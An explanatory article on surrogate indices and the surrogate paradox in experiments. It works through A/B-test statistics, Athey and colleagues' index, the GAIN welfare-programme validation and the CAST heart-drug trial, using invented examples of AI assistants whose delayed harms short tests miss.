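# Surrogate indices and the surrogate paradox: predicting delayed harms of AI features from short experiments

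## Why short experiments need substitutes for long-term outcomes

A surrogate is one or more early measurements that decision-makers use in place of an outcome they cannot wait for. In medicine, for example, people take blood pressure drugs to prevent strokes and heart attacks, but those may be decades away, so regulators accept a fall in blood pressure as evidence that a drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, which American law requires it to publish, includes blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and many other such markers. Economists do something similar when they judge a job-training programme by its participants' earnings over the first few quarters, as do software companies when they decide whether to give a new feature to everybody after an experiment of a week or two.

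Companies now test AI products in short experiments, but some of the harm these products can do takes months to appear. Statisticians and economists have developed the surrogate index to combine several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They have also described the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves an early measurement but makes the long-term outcome worse.

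### What an A/B test measures

An A/B test, also called an online controlled experiment, is a randomised trial on the users of a product. Software randomly assigns each user to either a treatment group, which gets the change under test, or a control group, which keeps the existing product. Users stay in the same group from visit to visit while the software logs what they do. At the end, analysts compare the two groups.

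*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing of ads with extra links into the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, but measures of user engagement got worse and pages loaded more slowly, probably because the larger ads took up more of the page. The team compensated by showing fewer ads per search, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users.

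Random assignment lets experimenters conclude that the change caused the difference. Without it, comparisons between users can be very misleading. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of Office 365, where customers who see more error messages and suffer more crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users run into more crashes by using the product more, and they seldom cancel. An A/B test divides heavy users roughly equally between the two groups, along with every other kind of user, including kinds that nobody thought to record.

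The quantity that analysts want is the treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome that the change causes. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, write it in terms of two hypothetical results for each user: Y(1), what the user would do with the change, and Y(0), what the same user would do without it. The treatment effect is then

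τ = average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all users.

Nobody can observe both results for one person, so analysts estimate τ by subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's average. The estimate is sound if one user's behaviour does not depend on which group other users are in. That condition sometimes fails, for example when a new messaging feature leads treated users to send more messages. Their friends in the control group will probably reply more, which shrinks the measured difference.

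An experiment needs more users to detect smaller effects. A common rule of thumb puts the number needed in each group at 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement (how much it varies from user to user) and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as δ. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a shop whose visitors spend an average of $1.25 each. To detect a 5% change in spending, the shop needs about 147,000 users per group. To detect a 0.02% change, which could be worth $10 million a year to a very large company, it would need 9.2 billion users per group, which is more than the world's population.

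Everything so far concerns the measurement window, the period in which the experiment records outcomes. Larsen and colleagues stress that the treatment effect varies over time. Users may click on something because it is new and then lose interest, or dislike a change at first and later come to like it. An effect measured on day 14 may therefore differ from the effect at a later date.

### Why the window is short

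Most of the industry's online experiments ran for two weeks or less, according to *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019). The summit, held in December 2018, brought together thirty-four specialists from thirteen organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Netflix. Together, these organisations had tested more than 100,000 treatments in a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), based on a more recent workshop with participants from fifteen platforms, reports a wider range, with typical experiments lasting from three days to three months. It also reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year.

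Experiments on AI products are also short. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the experiments behind a new model for Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Most of these experiments ran for at least seven days, some for fourteen, and the shortest for five.

Companies run short experiments partly because they have many ideas to test and most ideas fail. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. A company with that success rate does better to try many ideas quickly than a few slowly. A long experiment also withholds a good feature from the control group or leaves the treatment group with a bad one.

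Long experiments also become less reliable as they run. Many websites recognise visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser, which people delete or leave behind when they switch devices. Larsen and colleagues cite losses of more than 75% of users in long tests for this reason, and some of the lost users return under a new identity and end up in the other group. A product that requires an account largely avoids this problem, but the company still has to wait for results. Stopping the experiment and measuring the same users months later doesn't always work either. Bing tried this to learn the long-term effect of heavy advertising, but many users in the heavy-advertising group had given up on Bing by then, and those who remained were no longer comparable with the control group.

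Some companies run long-term experiments, which keep a control group for months or years. Participants in the 2026 workshop knew of at least seven platforms that had tested a single feature for three months or more, but these are exceptions among tens of thousands of tests a year. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who worked with data from the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that companies expect updates to persist long after launch but use short-term results to decide whether to launch them.

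### Outcome, proxy and surrogate

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use the term "primary outcome" for the outcome a decision is ultimately about. In one of their examples, an education ministry considering smaller classes cares about pupils' adult earnings but has to decide when it has only test scores. In another, doctors testing a cancer treatment care about survival but measure tumour size. For a digital platform, Sigerson and colleagues' standard problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how many people will use the service daily in six months' time. They add that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

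A proxy is any short-term measurement that people hope is informative about a later outcome. One example from the Copilot experiments is the number of suggested characters that a programmer accepts and has not undone 30 seconds or five minutes later. Another is the share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days. Both are sensible signs that a suggestion was worth having, but neither would detect a faulty line of code that is still there after five minutes and breaks something the following month.

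A surrogate is a proxy, or a set of proxies, used in place of the outcome when judging a treatment. Return visits tracked on a dashboard are a proxy, and they become a surrogate when the company launches a feature because they went up. Whether that decision is sound depends largely on how good the evidence is that the proxy predicts the outcome. American drug law recognises two grades of such evidence. A marker that is "known to predict clinical benefit" can support ordinary approval, and one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval. Software companies decide for themselves whether to set such standards and what they should be.

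Kohavi and Longbotham warn against using short-term profit as a proxy, because a company can increase it by raising prices even as it drives customers away. For a search engine, they prefer sessions per user, which measures how often people come back. In medicine, *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* lists rare outcomes and long follow-up among the reasons for using surrogates, but cautions that surrogates may fail to capture harms. There is no particular reason to expect a marker chosen because it tracks a drug's benefit to track its side effects too. Similarly, a measure of how useful people find an AI assistant need not track the harms the assistant causes.

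### Three kinds of lateness

"Delayed harm" covers three situations, and they leave different traces in a two-week experiment.

Some harms happen after an experiment has ended. In January, for example, a user in a short experiment might give an AI assistant standing permission to pay invoices, and in August the assistant might pay a forged one. The experiment's records cannot include that loss, and at most they show circumstances that made it more likely, such as how broad the permission was.

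In other cases the harm happens early but is discovered late. For example, the assistant deletes a folder on the third day of the experiment, and the owner doesn't look for it until the end of the tax year. The experiment's records may well contain the deletion, but nobody yet knows it was a mistake.

Epidemiologists call these two stretches of time the induction period and the latency period. For cancer, Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, define induction as the time from first exposure until cells turn malignant, and latency as the time from then until symptoms or detection. They say that in practice researchers can rarely tell the two apart and tend to combine them. The periods are easier to separate in software, because if the assistant logs its actions, an investigator can often date the harmful one to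 the second.

Finally, harm can build up with use. Advertising is the best-documented case. In an experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. We can also expect the effects of AI assistants to change over time, because people learn what an assistant can do and alter what they ask of it. Li's *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) uses a small constructed example to show how far this can distort a comparison. Two models help users write emails, and a draft counts as a success if it is usable. Both models succeed on 90% of routine emails, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, so most of its users go on to try a difficult email, while most users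 of the old model ask for another routine one. In the second round, the new model succeeds 72% of the time and the old model 83%, even though the new model does at least as well on both kinds of email, because more of its requests are difficult.

Growing trust could similarly increase the risk. A user who lets an assistant sort email in the first week may let it move money by the third month, but a fourteen-day experiment would measure only the risk of sorting email.

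### An invented example

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that asks for confirmation before it deletes a file, sends a payment or shares a document. The company builds a feature that lets the assistant act without asking, and tests it for 14 days on two groups of a million users each. It fears a severe loss, meaning deleted files, a wrong payment or leaked data. All figures are fictional, and the yearly ones are the true rates, which the company does not know.

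| | Control (assistant asks first) | Treatment (assistant acts without asking) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tasks completed in 14 days | baseline | 4% higher |
| Return visits in 14 days | baseline | 1% higher |
| Severe losses over 12 months | 20 | 40 |
| Severe losses that come to light within 14 days (5%) | 1 | 2 |

The feature doubles the rate of severe losses from 20 to 40 per million users a year. If the company gave it to 100 million people, it would cause about 2,000 additional losses a year.

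The experiment can easily detect the gain in completed tasks. By the rule of thumb above, a million users per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of tasks per user is about equal to the mean, that is a change of 0.4%, a tenth of the feature's effect. The losses are much harder to detect because only 5% of a year's cases come to light within the window, so the expected count is one in the control group and two in the treatment group. If losses strike users independently, the treatment group will show no more losses than the control group in roughly 39% of such experiments.

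So the company sees more work done, more people coming back, and a few bad incidents that could be due to chance. It would very likely launch. That might even be the right decision, since some people would accept twenty extra losses per million users in exchange for an assistant that gets more done. But the company would be making that decision without knowing about the extra losses.

A developer cannot wait a year to see the effects of every AI feature, so it has to rely on what it can measure in two weeks. When can these early measurements substitute for the long-term outcome? Can they still do so when that outcome is a failure that affects a few dozen people in a million, mostly after measurement has ended?

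## How a surrogate index is built and when it is correct

A two-week experiment contains no 12-month outcomes, but a company usually has them for people who signed up a year or more earlier. The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues combines the two sets of data. Analysts learn from the earlier users how early behaviour relates to the long-term outcome and use that relationship to predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment. They then compare the average prediction in the treatment group with the average in the control group.

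### From two datasets to one estimate

For each person in the experiment, the analysts know the group (W, 1 for treatment and 0 for control), characteristics from before the experiment (X), such as country or device type, and the surrogates (S). They do not know the long-term outcome (Y). The older records contain X, S and Y but not W, often because the treatment did not exist yet.

| | Characteristics (X) | Treatment (W) | Surrogates (S) | Long-term outcome (Y) |
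|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | known | known | known | missing |
| Older records | known | missing | known | known |

The surrogate index is the average outcome in the older records among people with given surrogates and characteristics:

E[Y | S, X].

E stands for an average, and the bar means "among people with these values of". Few people share exactly the same values, so analysts estimate the index with a regression or a machine-learning model. They apply the fitted model to each person in the experiment and subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

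In a linear model, where each surrogate adds a fixed amount per unit, the calculation is shorter:

estimated effect on Y = b₁ × (effect on S₁) + b₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ come from the older records, and the effects on the surrogates come from the experiment.

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant by subscription and wants to know how a new feature will affect retention, the share of subscribers still paying after 12 months. It chooses two surrogates from the first 14 days: the number of days on which a subscriber used the assistant, and the number of times the subscriber reversed something the assistant had done. A regression on last year's subscribers gives

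predicted retention = 0.40 + 0.03 × active days − 0.02 × reversals.

A subscriber with ten active days and one reversal therefore has a predicted 68% chance of staying. The experiment then produces these results (all figures are invented):

| | Control | Treatment | Effect | Contribution to retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 points |
| Reversals | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 points |
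| Predicted 12-month retention | 54.0% | 54.7% | | +0.7 points |

The feature brings people back more often, but they have to undo more of what the assistant does. Without an index, the team would have to argue about which result mattered more. Athey and colleagues note that researchers in this position often play down measurements that show no statistically significant effect and weigh the rest in a somewhat ad hoc way. The index weights each measurement by how well it predicted retention in the past.

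Analysts can also estimate the same quantity using what Athey and colleagues call the surrogate score, the probability that a person with given surrogates was in the treatment group. They estimate this score from the experiment, then compare two weighted averages of actual outcomes in the older records. One average gives more weight to people whose early behaviour resembles the treatment group's, and the other gives more weight to people who resemble the control group. A third estimator combines the two methods and is correct if the models behind either method are right.

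### The assumptions behind the estimate

The estimate equals the true treatment effect under three assumptions, which Athey and colleagues call unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability.

Unconfoundedness, or unconfounded assignment, means that a person's group is unrelated to how that person would fare in either group:

W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1) | X, in the experiment.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". S(1) and S(0) are the surrogates a person would have with and without the treatment, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the corresponding outcomes. Random assignment guarantees this independence, so an A/B test meets the assumption.

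Surrogacy means that, once the surrogates are known, the treatment says nothing more about the outcome:

W ⊥ Y | S, X, in the experiment.

If surrogacy holds, subscribers in the example with eight active days and two reversals are equally likely to stay for a year whether or not they had the feature.

Comparability means that the surrogates predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older records. If P marks which of the two datasets a person comes from, then

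P ⊥ Y | S, X.

For the surrogate index to be correct, a subscriber with eight active days and two reversals this year must be as likely to stay as a similar subscriber was last year. A cheaper competitor could make this year's subscriber less likely to stay, even if the product hasn't changed.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* treats both surrogacy and comparability as a kind of constancy. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy as a relationship between early and late outcomes that is the same in the treatment and control groups, and comparability as a relationship that is the same in past and present experiments. Together they justify the substitution at the heart of the method:

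E[Y | S, X, W, experiment] = E[Y | S, X, experiment] = E[Y | S, X, older records].

The first equality follows from surrogacy and the second from comparability. Analysts estimate the quantity on the right because they cannot directly estimate the one on the left, which is the one they want.

Comparability also requires the older records to cover the behaviour seen in the experiment. If a new feature leads some people to hand over 200 tasks a day, and nobody in the older records handed over more than 50, the prediction for these people is an extrapolation. The surrogates must also measure the same thing in both datasets. This may not hold for AI products, since an "active day" with an assistant that waits for instructions differs from one with an assistant that works unprompted overnight.

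If surrogacy or comparability fails, the calculation still correctly measures the treatment's effect on the index, which is a weighted combination of early measurements, but that effect may not equal the effect on the outcome.

### Prentice's criterion

The surrogacy assumption comes from medical statistics. In 1989 a group of statisticians published papers on surrogates in cancer, heart disease and eye disease. Some of them defined a surrogate loosely, as a measurement that "relates in some way" to the outcome of interest. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave a much stricter definition, under which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome.

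Prentice required that the rate of the outcome at any time not depend on the treatment, given the surrogate's history up to then. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome.

One of Prentice's examples shows how demanding this is. Researchers in Seattle wanted to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers it prevented, without waiting to count deaths. This works only if the definition of "advanced" meets two requirements, and a definition that meets one may well fail the other. Women without an advanced cancer must have the same risk of dying of breast cancer whether or not they were screened, so the definition has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Women with an advanced cancer must also have the same risk whether or not they were screened, so the definition has to be narrow enough that screening makes no further difference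 to their prospects.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work as a surrogate when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, if a company finds that return visits are a good surrogate when testing changes to a page's layout, it has learned little about whether they are a good surrogate when testing an AI assistant that can spend money.

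Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates, because a surrogate must have exactly the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment compared. In one large trial, the intervention improved blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

Prentice's definition concerns only whether a treatment has an effect. Athey and colleagues also want to estimate the effect's size, so they need to know how much the outcome changes with the surrogate. Earlier statisticians had generally taken that relationship as given. Athey and colleagues estimate it from a second dataset, so they must explicitly assume that the two datasets are comparable, an assumption Prentice did not state.

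### How surrogacy fails, and why several surrogates help

Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogates. If the subscription company's new feature causes an expensive mistake in month five, some subscribers will leave because of it, however many active days they had in their first fortnight. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), such bypasses are common in practice.

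The index can also be wrong when the feature affects the outcome only through the surrogates. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this happens when the surrogates and the outcome share a hidden cause. Free time is a plausible example, since people with more of it use an assistant on more days and are also more likely to keep their subscription. In the older records, each additional active day goes with 3 more points of retention, but part of that difference is due to free time. A feature that sends more notifications may add active days without giving anyone more free time. Some treatment users with eight active days would then have had only seven without the notifications. They have less free time than control users with eight active days and are less likely to stay, so the index overestimates the feature's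 benefit.

Participants in the workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues expected this kind of bias on their own platforms. Those from media platforms doubted that anyone could ever fully separate short-term engagement from the other reasons active people stay active.

Several surrogates are safer than one because together they can cover more of the paths from treatment to outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an educational programme that raises wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. A mathematics test alone would miss two of the three paths. Several surrogates also help when each is a noisy measure of the same thing, such as a written and an oral exam that test the same skill. The two exams together may still miss part of the skill, but the error will be smaller than with either alone.

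A single surrogate is also easier to inflate. In another of their examples, an advertiser learns the relationship between clicks and purchases from informative advertisements, then uses it to predict purchases from a clickbait advertisement. The prediction is too high because many of the clicks come from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error, since people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

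Suppose the company in the subscription example had used only active days as a surrogate. Active subscribers also make slightly more reversals, so a regression without reversals might give 2.8 points of retention per active day instead of 3. The estimated effect of the feature would then be 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 points, twice the estimate that uses both surrogates.

But extra surrogates can only cover paths that leave some sign within the measurement window. A hundred measurements from the first two weeks would still miss the mistake in month five unless one of them captured something that made the mistake more likely.

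### Why a prediction can be more precise than the outcome

If surrogacy holds, the index can estimate the feature's effect on retention more precisely than waiting a year and counting who stayed. Whether someone is still paying after 12 months depends on many things unrelated to the feature, such as losing a job or moving to an employer that provides another assistant. These add noise to an average of actual outcomes, where each subscriber counts as 0 or 1. The index replaces each outcome with a predicted probability, such as 0.68, and these probabilities vary much less.

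In the example, suppose active days have a standard deviation of 4, reversals have one of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.2. The predictions then have a standard deviation of about 0.12, against 0.50 for actual retention. By the rule of thumb 16σ²/δ², an experiment needs about 81,000 subscribers per group to detect a change of 0.7 points in actual retention, but only about 4,600 to detect it in the index. (This assumes that the older records are numerous enough to pin down the coefficients almost exactly.)

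In the 2019 version of their paper, Athey and colleagues explain the gain in precision with a job programme that affects people's careers only through the first job they get. What happens to their employment afterwards only adds noise to an estimate of the programme's effect, so leaving it out makes the estimate more precise. For the same reason, the most precise index uses the smallest set of surrogates that satisfies surrogacy. This is in tension with the advice to use many surrogates for safety.

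The index's precision depends entirely on the assumption. In the subscription example, active days and reversals account for only about 6% of the variation in retention, and the index treats the other 94% as unrelated to the feature. If some of that variation is related to the feature, the confidence interval will be narrow but centered on the wrong value. Sigerson and colleagues report that confidence intervals for indices are often much narrower than those for the long-term outcome, particularly when the proxies explain little of that outcome, and that these intervals leave out uncertainty about confounding.

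The 2019 paper finds the largest gains in precision for rare events such as deaths, because early measurements leave most of the variation in them unexplained. But when more variation is unexplained, the index can also miss a larger effect of the treatment, so the conditions that allow a large gain in precision also allow a large error. An index for severe losses caused by an AI assistant would look very precise but would depend almost completely on surrogacy.

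### The GAIN test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. The research organisation MDRC had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group, and nine years of employment records were available for both. Since the long-term effect was known, the researchers could check whether they would have been able to estimate it sooner with an index.

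They treated Riverside county as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and set aside its long-term outcomes. For the older records they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and set aside who had been in the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter after assignment. The long-term outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person had a job.

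The programme in Riverside raised that share by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming the average effect over those six quarters would continue gave 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's effect faded with time. For earnings, the actual effect was $249 a quarter, the index gave $239, and assuming the early effect would continue gave $327.

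The table shows the employment estimates, in percentage points, for different amounts of early data. The last two columns give t-statistics from tests of the assumptions. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are evidence against the assumption being tested.

| Quarters of data | Early effect extended | Surrogate index (standard error) | Test of surrogacy | Test of comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
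| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) | 2.6 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.7 | −5.0 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 (0.9) | −1.8 | −3.6 |

With one quarter of data, the index estimated only about a sixth of the true effect, and its small standard error did not reflect how far off it was. The estimate stabilized after about six quarters, but a researcher in the 1980s could have confirmed this only by waiting for more data. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026), which used the GAIN data to predict how the effect differs from person to person, also found that errors shrank as the number of quarters rose from 2 to 12.

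According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the index reduces standard errors by 35%. This matches the 2019 version, in which the index was fitted on Riverside's own treatment group and the standard errors were 0.7 points for the index and 1.1 for the actual outcome. In the 2025 estimates, the reduction is larger, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

Athey and colleagues then used the data they had set aside to test the assumptions. For surrogacy, they checked whether being in the programme still predicted long-term employment in Riverside among people with the same surrogate values and characteristics. With one quarter of data, a difference of 5.2 points remained. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. This doesn't prove that surrogacy held, because with a standard error of 0.8 points the true difference could be as large as 2 points, almost a third of the programme's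 effect.

Comparability failed its test. With six quarters of data, employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same surrogates and characteristics, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Oddly, the evidence against comparability was strongest at 12 quarters, when the index was very close to the truth, and weak at one quarter, when the index was far off.

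This is probably because the index estimates a difference between two groups in the same county. If everybody in Riverside did 1.1 points worse than predicted, the error would be the same in the treatment and control groups and would cancel out. A failure of comparability biases the estimate when the gap between predicted and actual outcomes varies with the surrogates, for example if having a job in the sixth quarter predicted later employment more strongly in Los Angeles than in Riverside. The test measures only the average gap, so it can reject comparability when the failure is harmless and miss a harmful failure in which the gaps average out to zero.

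*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to estimate how a company's attempt to retain subscribers affected its revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Targeting customers based on their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

GAIN was a favourable case because the surrogates were early versions of the outcome, the older records came from the same programme in other counties, and the programme influenced participants mostly at the start. In the 2019 paper, Athey and colleagues suggest that it mainly changed the course of people's employment in the first few quarters, and that later rises and falls had other causes. A permanent change to a product, by contrast, keeps affecting users after the experiment ends, which Sigerson and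 colleagues say violates the classical surrogacy assumptions by definition.

### No test without the long-term outcome

A company with a two-week experiment cannot run the tests that Athey and colleagues ran on GAIN. Surrogacy concerns how treatment and outcome are related among people with the same surrogates, and the company doesn't know both treatment and outcome for anyone. Athey and colleagues prove that, with data of this kind, unconfounded assignment, surrogacy and comparability together have no testable implications, because any two such datasets are consistent with all three assumptions being true.

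Suppose surrogacy and comparability hold for the subscription company. Retention is 54.0% in the control group and 54.7% in the treatment group, exactly as the index predicts. Suppose instead that the feature makes expensive mistakes from month five onwards, and that subscribers who have it are 0.7 percentage points less likely to stay than control subscribers with the same active days and reversals. Retention is then 54.0% in both groups, so the feature has no effect on it. On day 14 the company's data (active days, reversals and last year's records) are identical in both cases, so a larger experiment or a better prediction model would not help to tell them apart.

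The theorem concerns the independence statements, but analysts can still check whether the older records include people whose surrogates resemble those in the experiment. They can also run a partial test by treating a later surrogate as the outcome. The subscription company could use the first seven days to predict active days in the second week, then compare the predicted treatment effect with the actual one. In GAIN, the 2019 paper found that an index based on six quarters closely tracked the programme's actual effect on average employment over every period up to nine years. Researchers could therefore have gained confidence in the index after three or four years.

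This kind of check itself assumes that surrogates good enough for the intermediate outcome are good enough for the final one. A failed check is a clear warning, but a successful one is more reassuring when the final outcome continues the intermediate one, as later employment continues earlier employment. The subscription company's check on the second week would succeed even if the feature began making mistakes in month five.

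## The surrogate paradox: better proxy, worse outcome

People often have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die of heart disease. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe how one such drug won approval because it reduced irregular beats, but later trials linked it to more cardiac deaths.

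The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) settled the matter. Its hypothesis, according to Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, was that suppressing irregular beats in heart attack survivors would lower their risk of dying from an arrhythmia. Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to reach 4,400. Each patient first tried the drugs, and doctors enrolled only those who responded. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the requirement as 80–90% suppression of the irregular beats, so the surrogate had already improved in every patient who was enrolled. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which.

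In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because deaths from arrhythmia were 3.6 times as common on the drugs as on placebo. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
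| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The two groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, angina or further non-fatal heart attacks, so doctors who had used all of these as surrogates alongside irregular beats would still have had no warning. The investigators did not know how the drugs had killed people. They stopped the moricizine trial too in August 1991, partly because *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* found excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

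### Chen, Geng and Jia's definition

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the phenomenon its name and a definition. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, and with higher values of S and Y being better, a surrogate paradox occurs when

effect of W on S > 0, effect of S on Y > 0, but effect of W on Y < 0.

All three are average causal effects. The effect of S on Y is how much the average outcome would change if someone raised the surrogate directly and changed nothing else. Chen and colleagues showed that a positive effect of the treatment on S and a positive effect of S on Y do not guarantee a positive effect of the treatment on Y. They call a surrogate "consistent" if it avoids this paradox.

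Other writers use a looser definition, in which S only has to be associated with better outcomes in the data. Under either definition, the outcome has to get worse. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, cite the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which cleared plaque from the brain but, in their account, made no difference to patients. On that account, aducanumab is an example of a failed surrogate but not of the paradox.

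A formula helps to show where a reversal can come from. Suppose the treatment changes person i's surrogate by aᵢ, each unit of the surrogate changes that person's outcome by bᵢ, and the treatment also changes the outcome by dᵢ through other paths. Then

average effect on Y = average d + (average a × average b) + covariance of a and b.

Someone who judges a treatment by its surrogate considers only the middle term. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions: a harmful direct effect (d), a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome that leads analysts to misjudge b, or a mismatch between the people whose surrogate improves and the people whose outcome depends on it (the covariance).

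### A harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate

CAST's totals can illustrate this route, although nobody knows how many deaths the drugs prevented and how many they caused. Suppose that suppressing the irregular beats would, on its own, have cut deaths over ten months from 3.5% to 1.5%, but that the drugs also killed 6.8% of patients in some other way. Total mortality on the drugs would then be 8.3%, as in the trial. The drugs would have more than doubled the death rate even though the theory behind the surrogate was correct.

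The previous chapter's expensive mistake in month five was a bypass of this kind, just large enough to cancel the predicted gain in retention. A slightly larger one would have reduced retention. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* includes a diagram of the extreme case, in which a treatment affects the surrogate and survival through completely separate paths.

A big improvement in the surrogate leaves a margin of safety if the harm stays the same size. But a higher dose of a drug may increase both the benefit and the harm, and so may a stronger version of a software feature. An AI assistant that acts without asking in twice as many situations will probably finish more tasks but also make serious mistakes more often.

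### A common cause behind surrogate and outcome

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a subscription product has equal numbers of casual users and enthusiasts, and within each group, half use it more than the other half.

| Users (a quarter each) | Active days in 14 | Still subscribed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Casual, lighter use | 2 | 52% |
| Casual, heavier use | 6 | 48% |
| Enthusiast, lighter use | 8 | 82% |
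| Enthusiast, heavier use | 12 | 78% |

Among users of the same kind, each extra active day lowers retention by one point, perhaps because people who use the product more get tired of it sooner. But enthusiasts are both more active and more loyal, so a straight line fitted to all four groups rises by 3.2 points per active day. If the company adds reminders that give every user one more active day, retention falls by one point, although the line predicts a 3.2-point rise.

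This is the same bias as in the earlier free-time example, but here it is large enough to reverse the sign. Random assignment doesn't prevent it, because the error is in the 3.2, which comes from people who chose how active to be. If the records showed which users were enthusiasts, analysts could include that among the user characteristics and get the right answer.

This example is not a paradox under Chen and colleagues' definition, because raising active days does harm retention. But just as in a paradox, the company sees the surrogate rise and the outcome fall, even though the two are positively correlated.

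A common cause could explain only part of the CAST result. Damage to the heart muscle might produce both irregular beats and deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would have removed a symptom and left the damage. That would explain why the drugs did no good, but not the 37 additional deaths, so the drugs must also have done some harm of their own.

### Improvement in the wrong people

Suppose that for 80% of users a treatment raises S by 1, but S has no effect on Y. For the other 20%, the treatment lowers S by 1, and each unit of S adds 1 to Y. The averages are:

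- effect of the treatment on S: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6
- effect of S on Y: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = +0.2
- effect of the treatment on Y: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2

Multiplying the first two averages would give a predicted effect of +0.12. The covariance of a and b is −0.32, which accounts for the whole difference between the predicted and actual effects. There is no bypass, and S does cause Y.

A redesign that simplifies an AI assistant could produce this pattern. Hobbyists, who were never going to pay for long, might use the assistant more. Professionals, who renew only if the assistant is part of their daily work, might use it less because the redesign made the functions they need harder to find. The dashboard would show rising use, and use does affect renewals on average.

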